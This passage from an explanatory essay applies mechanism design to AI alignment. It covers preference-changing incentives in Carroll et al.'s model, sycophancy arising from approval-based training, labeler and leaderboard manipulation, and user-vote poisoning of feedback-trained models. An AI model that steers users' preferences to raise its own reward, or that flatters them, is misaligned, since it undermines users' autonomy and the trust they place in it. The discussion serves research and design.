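Human institutions may change people in this way too. The best-known evidence is from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay if a parent came late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. For comparison, a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

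| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine was supposed to reduce lateness, but late pick-ups doubled and stayed high after it ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The first is that parents may have learned from the fine how severely the centre would punish lateness. Their contract didn't say what would happen to people who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. When the centre announced a small fine, they concluded that nothing worse would happen, and they still believed this after the fine ended. If so, the fine changed parents' beliefs but not what they wanted.

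Alternatively, the fine may have changed what lateness meant to parents. They had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. Once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked, and they kept this attitude when the price dropped to zero. Gneezy and Rustichini can't rule out either explanation, so the study doesn't prove that the fine changed anyone's preferences.

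If parents had only learned how lenient the centres were, a designer could have avoided the problem by writing serious penalties into the contract from the start. But if the fine turned a favour into a purchase, even a complete contract might have done the same. Either way, withdrawing the fine didn't bring back the old behaviour within four weeks, so engineers can't assume that withdrawing an AI policy will undo its effects on people.

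The economist Samuel Bowles has argued that incentives can alter social preferences, such as a wish to be fair or to spare others trouble. A rule designed for selfish people might then make people more selfish. In a 2012 survey of experiments, Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes wrote that an incentive could affect these preferences either by giving people a cue about what kind of situation they are in or by gradually changing the preferences they learn. They also found cases where incentives strengthened social preferences.

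The later evidence on fines is mixed. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment and had the economist Ariel Rubinstein telephone the centres' managers about it. Late pick-ups again rose under the fine, and this time they rose significantly further after it ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. But in later online surveys, people who read about a similar day-care centre said that a fine would make them come late less often, and they returned to their original answers once it was removed. Observed behaviour is better evidence than survey answers, but the field evidence comes from only twelve centres with fines.

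### Changes that people choose for themselves

Economists can deal with a change of type if people make it deliberately before the mechanism runs. In the second-price auction, a painting was worth 10 to Ana and 7 to Ben. Suppose Ben can spend 1 on better lighting for his living room, which would make the painting worth 12 to him. He would then win, pay 10 and gain 12 − 10 − 1 = 1. The painting's value to its owner would rise from 10 to 12 at a cost of 1, so the total gain would also be 1.

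Under the VCG rule, each person ends up with the total value minus an amount they can't affect. Ben therefore gains from an investment exactly when it raises the total by more than it costs, taking everyone else's values as given.

The repair works because Ben decides whether to buy the lighting and can measure its cost and benefit in money, which he values equally before and after. The hospital that bought new equipment because its power supply was reliable also chose its own change. Ana didn't choose to prefer the assistant, and whether the change benefited her depends on whether it is judged by her first preferences or her last.

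### A model in which the AI can change preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal description of this problem. (This is Micah Carroll, not the economist who studied linear contracts.) In the standard model of a learning AI, the AI observes the state of the world at each step, acts, and receives a reward from a fixed formula. In their dynamic-reward model, the reward also depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action aₜ affects both the next state of the world, sₜ₊₁, and the next cognitive state, θₜ₊₁. Over H steps, the AI tries to make this sum as large as possible:

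R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H).

Each θ has its own version of R, so the designer has to decide which θ should judge each step.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If the AI adds up the ratings as Bob gives them, showing him conspiracy theories gives a higher total over three or more steps than not showing them. Ana's assistant would have the same incentive, because her ratings add up to 10 + 12 = 22 with the chats and only 20 without them.

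Planning further ahead can increase the incentive to influence people. Suppose the chats annoyed Ana so much at first that she rated the first month at 0, but she still rated each later month at 12 instead of 10. An assistant that planned at least seven months ahead would then start chatting. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases in which one irreversible action changes a person's preferences. If the long-run average rating can be higher after the change than before it, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile.

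A short horizon doesn't solve the problem, because some influence increases the system's reward immediately and does harm later. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead will recommend clickbait because people click on it now, even though they lose trust in the recommendations afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned AI should maximise.

| Notion | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
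|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those they have at the end | Ignores all their earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those they had at the start | Can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts reward | Those they would have had without the AI | Can't count improvements the AI makes possible, and can still reward influence |
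| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, which must develop as they would without the AI | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Misses later harm and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to know which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

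ParetoUD (short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) requires the AI's policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences. If two policies meet this requirement, and one is better than the other according to some preferences and worse according to none, ParetoUD rules out the worse one.

Judging an AI by a person's initial preferences can require it to keep serving them after the person has changed, even though the AI seems to have no reason to change them itself. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet, and he comes to hate being one. By his original preferences, the AI should keep him writing poetry indefinitely. The natural shifts reward has the same problem,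 because without the AI Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

These difficulties arise even though the designer in the model knows all of a person's possible preferences and how the AI's actions change them. Better methods for learning preferences therefore won't settle which ones should count.

### Evidence from conversations with AI

Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to the final reward, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Raters may honestly report preferences that the answer has just changed. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that ratings which favour affirmation predictably lead to sycophancy, in which a model echoes users' beliefs. It notes that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models overly flattering. According to *A Rational Analysis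 of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), earlier research found that talking to sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. This finding suggests that training on approval can change users' opinions, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from the training.

AI can change people's opinions when instructed to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for positions on British policy. Among the people the researchers later questioned again, the conversation initially raised agreement by 12.9 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, but only 1.9 points of this effect remained after five to ten months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In a much smaller experiment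 with about 50 people, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in moral judgement lasted at least two weeks.

In the study closest to Ana's case, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to have 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They assigned the type of topic at random and didn't ask the AI to persuade anyone. Before and after, they asked people whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues.

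| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Across all three groups, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Every participant used the AI, so the study can't show what would have happened without it, but the random assignment gives good evidence that the content of the conversations mattered. The answers are people's own reports, not records of whom they turned to for support.

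As in Haifa, it isn't clear whether people's preferences changed or they had learned something. In shorter experiments by the same researchers, people found the AI more supportive than they had expected. Someone who tries a new food and likes it has learned about the food, and we wouldn't usually call that manipulation. But a company that earned more when people confided in its AI would profit either way. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for systems that gradually turn their own objectives into their users' wishes.

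### Judging by initial preferences

Engineers could keep the specification from the earlier sections and fix the types at the start. The specification is then o ∈ F(θ⁰), where θ⁰ is people's initial preferences, o is the outcome and F(θ⁰) is the set of outcomes acceptable by those preferences. Under this specification, the change in Ana's Fridays would be a loss.

Whoever chooses the starting date has a lot of power over the result. If the engineers record Ana's preferences before the first chat, the chats look harmful, but if they record them a month later, her evenings with the assistant look ideal. Updating the record regularly doesn't help, because each update includes any changes the AI has already made to her preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants also take the user's currently inferred preferences as their target.

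This approach also makes it harder for people to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks for fast food. An AI that always follows the first request protects her from temptation, but it also ignores her if she has thought it over and decided the diet was a mistake.

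### Satisfying every preference the AI could induce

A stricter specification requires o ∈ F(θ) for every θ that the AI could bring about. ParetoUD is a version of this where "acceptable" means at least as good as inaction. The designer doesn't have to decide which of Ana's preferences are the real ones, and the AI can't satisfy the specification by changing them. The daily chats would fail because, by her first preferences, they reduce the value of the two months from 20 to 12.

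Like a guarantee that covers every message, this guarantee requires a single outcome to belong to many acceptable sets at once, and often no outcome does. It also gets harder to satisfy as AI becomes more persuasive. If an AI could turn someone into a fanatic who objected to any compromise, the guarantee would rule out every compromise, even if the AI never used that ability.

Someone also has to decide what counts as inaction. This is fairly clear for an assistant that Ana has not yet installed, but an AI that already runs a town's electricity supply could cause a blackout by doing nothing.

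The requirement adds no burden for safety properties that don't depend on preferences. For example, a load below 3,000 kilowatts is within the power line's capacity whatever the AI has led people to want.

### Limiting influence to a baseline

Engineers could instead allow the AI to change preferences by a limited amount. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes comparing the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. Let Δₜ be the distance between the preferences a person would have on average at time t under π and under π₀. The AI must keep each Δₜ below one limit and their sum below a second limit, called the influence budget.

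Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large changes. Suppose we measure Ana's opinion on a scale, and the AI has an even chance of pushing it ten points up or ten points down. Her average opinion stays the same, so the AI uses none of its budget. A designer could fix this by comparing the full range of possible results.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. Data from Shi and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. In two experiments, people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, and asked which they would choose in future. The first-choice percentages below are calculated from the group sizes in the paper.

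| Talked to | Chose AI beforehand | Chose AI for the future |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Talking to the AI raised the share of people who would choose AI by 24.6 percentage points compared with talking to a stranger, but by only 2.4 points compared with what the same people had chosen a few minutes earlier. Most of the larger figure comes from people who became more willing to talk to a human after talking to one. A developer who could choose between these baselines could make the same chatbot pass or fail.

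Any baseline also treats some course of development as acceptable. Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing the AI's effect with what would happen without intervention is inadequate when people's preferences are already becoming harmful, as with addiction or violence. A strict limit on changing preferences would stop an AI from helping someone lose the desire to gamble.

### Counting influence as an outcome

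Some changes in preferences are welcome. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main purpose of an AI tutor or therapist, and Kanwal and Tran regard it as natural and unavoidable. In an experiment with 400 people, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that reflective conversations with an AI made people more intellectually humble, and that the effect had not detectably declined after 14 days. Many people would welcome that change, but it would use up an influence budget just as a harmful one would.

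We can't tell good influence from bad by the numbers alone. Suppose Ana at first preferred to gamble online on Fridays, and chats with an assistant led her to prefer dinner with friends. Her table could contain the same values as before, but most people would now approve of the chats. Carroll and colleagues find the same thing when they tell a different story about the model with Bob.

Engineers could therefore count changes in preferences as part of the outcome. The outcome would describe both what happened on Ana's Fridays and how her preferences developed, and the specification would list the acceptable combinations. It might let the assistant help Ana enjoy exercise if she asked for that, but forbid it from making her prefer its company to her friends'. This seems the most promising of the four approaches because it doesn't treat all influence alike, but it requires someone to decide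 which combinations are acceptable.

Letting the person judge the outcome at the end doesn't work. One of Kanwal and Tran's conditions, reflective endorsement, requires that people not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judged by their final preferences. Ana's case would meet this condition, because by then she likes spending Fridays with the assistant. Kanwal and Tran combine it with other conditions, including the influence budget and a rule that the AI must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.

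If Ana sets the limits for her own assistant in advance, and nobody else's choices affect them, she has no reason to misstate what she wants. But if one AI influences a whole town, everyone shares one set of permitted changes, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies whenever there are three or more possible sets to choose from.

Ana's wishes about how her preferences should change are also preferences, so the assistant could talk her into lifting the limits. Engineers could require her to wait a month and confirm the decision without the assistant's help. That would give her time to reconsider, but she would have to wait just as long if she had good reasons for changing her mind.

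## Training AI on feedback from people who want different things

Ana can set limits for her own assistant, but companies usually train one language model for everybody, including people who disagree about how it should behave. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labelers see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score. They then train the AI to give high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

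Training AI on human feedback is a mechanism in which the labelers are the participants, their choices are the messages, and the trained AI's policy is the outcome. A labeler's type is what they want from the AI. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that labelers who understand how the system combines their choices may have a reason to misreport what they want.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability of choosing answer y over answer z depends on the gap between their rewards:

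P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

A score gap of 1 means the labeler picks the better answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The formula therefore treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences. Halpern and Micha explain that with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the fitted scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count would. Neural networks learned to manipulate this voting rule with only partial information about the other votes.

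### What one dishonest labeler can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k labelers who each judge n pairs of answers that the engineers choose. A labeler's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as detail or warmth. Labelers know their own weights but can answer as if they had different ones. The engineers want the policy with the highest average reward across labelers, and they don't pay labelers to be honest.

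In one of their examples, an AI can answer in either of two styles, each scored on two features, called detail and warmth here. Style A scores 0.5 on both, while style B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. The table shows what happens if Ana labels as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
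| Ana's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ana's reward according to her false labels | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total that the system calculates | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The lie makes the system choose B, so Ana gets 0.75 instead of 0.5 and Ben gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that nearly the same lie works against a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler.

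A single liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten labelers would each gain 1 from style A and nothing from style B, while an eleventh, Ana, would gain nothing from A and 0.01 from B. Style B rhymes, but nobody cares about rhyme. Ana labels as if she loved rhyme so much that B was worth slightly more than 10 to her. The system switches to B, and the labelers' total reward falls from 10 to 0.01. This can happen only if the system lets one person claim preferences as strong as those of the other ten combined. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one liar can destroy almost all of the achievable reward in such a system.

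### What a guarantee of honesty costs

They also prove that, with k labelers, any strategy-proof method does k times worse than the best policy in the worst case. Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. They all share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice gives a total value of 9.9, while any favourite gives about 1.

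The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each option becomes an answer with its own feature, and each voter's ranking becomes a labeler's weights. A strategy-proof training method would therefore give a strategy-proof voting rule. By Gibbard's theorem for lotteries, that rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules with only two possible outcomes.

1. A dictatorship picks somebody's favourite, for a total of about 1.
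2. A rule with only two possible outcomes can pick the shared second choice only if it is one of the two. Suppose there are 1,000 answers that could be everyone's second choice. The two-outcome rules in the lottery can't favour all of them, so at least one has a probability of no more than 2 in 1,000. Let that one be the answer that everybody ranks second.
3. The lottery then almost always picks an answer worth about 1 in total, when it could have had 9.9.

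Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the argument already assumes the system knows exactly what each labeler reports. If no answer gives anyone a negative reward, picking one of the k labelers at random and using their favourite answer achieves, on average, at least 1/k of the best possible total reward, so the theorem's bound can't be any worse than that.

### The pessimistic median

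Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this loss by restricting the problem. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows.

1. For each labeler separately, find the weights that best explain their choices. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the labeler might plausibly have. More comparisons make this range smaller.
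3. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights. Repeat this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it would get under any of those medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Taking the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If the median weight on humour is positive, a labeler who dislikes humour can't make the median negative by claiming to hate it.

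The algorithm also requires that the AI can set each feature independently. The algorithm can then turn each feature up or down according to the sign of its median weight, so the labelers in effect hold a separate majority vote on each one. If they could state their weights directly, honesty would be a dominant strategy. But assuming independent features rules out many real conflicts, since an answer can't be both very short and very detailed. It also rules out the example with Ana and Ben. An AI that could combine 0.75 of detail with 0.5 of warmth would have given Ana all the detail she wanted, and she would have had no reason to lie.

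In practice, the system has to estimate the weights from a limited number of choices. An error can change the sign of a median, and a labeler might gain by exaggerating to prevent this. The algorithm is therefore only approximately strategy-proof, which means that there is a limit on how much a labeler can gain by lying. With high probability, and leaving out a logarithmic factor, labeler i gains at most a constant times

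κᵢ √(d/n),

where d is the number of features and κᵢ measures how poorly the labeler's comparisons cover the policies the AI might adopt. If Ana never compares a funny answer with a serious one, the system can't estimate her weight on humour, and κᵢ is large. Her comparisons have to cover every possible policy, because a lie could steer the AI towards any of them. With good coverage, four times as many comparisons halve the limit.

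The bound on the loss in average reward, again without constants and logarithms, is

√(d/k) + C k √(d/n),

where C measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. Adding labelers makes √(d/k) smaller but k√(d/n) larger, so each labeler then has to judge more pairs. If C is 1, the two parts are equal when n = k³, which for 100 labelers means a million comparisons each. The true loss may be much smaller than the bound, but the bound says little about datasets of realistic size.

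Another problem is that √(d/k) relies on the median approaching the average as the group grows, which doesn't happen when opinion is lopsided. Suppose 60% of labelers give jokes a weight of 1 and 40% give them −5. The median is 1, so the AI tells jokes, even though the average is −1.4. Recruiting more labelers from the same population doesn't change this.

### When everyone is honest

Comparisons can mislead an AI even if nobody lies. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) assumes unlimited comparisons, no errors and no disagreement between labelers. It treats the requests that people send to the AI as the voters.

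Suppose an AI can't tell three kinds of request apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. These numbers fit one of their examples.

| Request | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Borda score | 4 | 2 | 3 |

C is the best strategy overall, but RLHF picks A because A has the highest Borda score. If C were worth only 0.1 each time, every comparison would come out the same way, but A would be the right choice. RLHF can't distinguish the two cases from comparisons alone, because they show which answer is better but not by how much.

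Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every method that learns only from comparisons. If the AI has m strategies, there is always some objective for which the trained AI does worse than the best possible AI by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. They suspect that this has held back training in careful reasoning. They had an AI model act as the labeler and choose between two correct answers to each of 50 questions. It usually chose the direct answer over one that rechecked its steps, though checking may be the better strategy overall because it catches mistakes on other questions.

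A strategy-proof rule wouldn't solve this, since everyone is already telling the truth. Asking labelers for a few numerical ratings would, and Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that needs surprisingly few. But ratings also make exaggeration easier, which may help dishonest labelers. For example, a labeler who wants A can rate it 10 and everything else 0.

### Do labelers have a reason to lie?

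A paid labeler who judges answers about spreadsheets probably doesn't care much which answer wins. They also couldn't plan a useful lie without knowing how the system combines choices and roughly what the other labelers want. Carelessness seems more common than strategic lying. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, treats low effort as a threat alongside dishonesty.

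Many labelers may not have a settled preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined people's judgments of how harmful various prompts were. Removing the least consistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Such a filter wouldn't catch a labeler who lied consistently, and the Bradley–Terry formula would treat that consistency as a strong preference.

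The motive to manipulate feedback is stronger when it comes from the public. Some websites rank AI models by asking visitors to compare anonymous answers, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as most reward models. These rankings affect which models people use and which companies get funding. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used more than 100,000 real votes to simulate manipulation and found that strategic voting could improve the rank of nearly every model tested. The study shows that companies could profit from manipulation, but it does not measure how many have tried it.

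Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's votes on a chatbot's answers could lastingly change a model trained on user feedback. An organised group with a political or commercial aim would have the motive and the patience to do this, so developers should worry more about manipulation of public feedback than of paid labeling.

### Voting on one question at a time

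The k-fold loss applies when labelers can have any preferences over the possible answers. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a narrower problem, in which each question has two possible answers and a person's total benefit is the sum of their benefits from each question. Voting on each question separately is then strategy-proof, for the same reason that majority rule between two options is.

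They also prove that ordinary RLHF approaches such a rule if labelers always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match those the AI will face. On average, each person then does as well as if the AI had picked a labeler at random for every question and followed their choice. Ana's lie about warmth worked because the system counted the strength of her preferences. If it counts only which answer she picks, lying just gets her an answer she likes less when she is drawn. Real labelers don't always choose the answer they prefer, so ordinary RLHF is only approximately strategy-proof.

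Ignoring how strongly people feel can lead to a worse choice, as it did with the jokes, because a majority that hardly cares can outvote a minority that cares a great deal. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from this has no upper limit for a random draw. But in real data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, the loss was limited because this pattern of preferences didn't arise.

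Their framework also lets engineers maximise total benefit while keeping every person's benefit above a chosen floor. Anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor gets extra weight. That could protect minorities, but it also gives people a reason to exaggerate how much an answer harms them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead gives groups influence in proportion to their size, and limits but does not eliminate what they can gain by misreporting.

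### Asking the public

Before training an AI, developers could also ask the public to agree on how it should behave. Halpern and Micha mention Collective Constitutional AI, which uses public input to write the principles for training a model, and the Habermas machine, an AI mediator that helps groups find positions they share.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies if at least three sets of principles could win, even when the procedure is a discussion that an AI summarises. A mediator might change people's views while helping them agree. Principles can also conflict, so somebody still has to decide how the AI should apply them.

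Everyone can read the result of public deliberation, so a sentence that a small group has slipped into a list of principles is much easier to notice than a bias spread across a million comparisons.

Another option is to train different models for different people, who then have no reason to lie. But this works only for behaviour that affects nobody except the user. If Ana wants help with a cyberattack, the model's answer can affect her neighbours too.

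### Accepting some manipulation

The best argument for a manipulable method is that it may serve people better on average. Estimates of how well RLHF does this vary widely, even when everyone answers honestly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) report in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that when users disagree, RLHF's average benefit can fall short of the best possible by a factor that grows exponentially with a parameter measuring how decisively people choose. Nash learning, an alternative that looks for a policy no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, keeps the factor to about half that parameter.

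In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues are more optimistic about RLHF. They find that it comes close to the best average when labelers compare answers like those the AI already produces. Otherwise, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

In the worst case, a strategy-proof method may achieve only 1/k of the best result, but one liar can make a manipulable method do even worse. The argument for accepting a manipulable method therefore depends on liars being rare or having little influence. That assumption seems reasonable for a chatbot's tone, particularly if developers limit how much any one labeler can affect the result and check for groups that vote together.

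It is much less reasonable for a rule against helping someone build a biological weapon. As with the town's dangerous plans, engineers can take that choice out of the vote, here by blocking such answers with a separate filter that they don't train on the same feedback.
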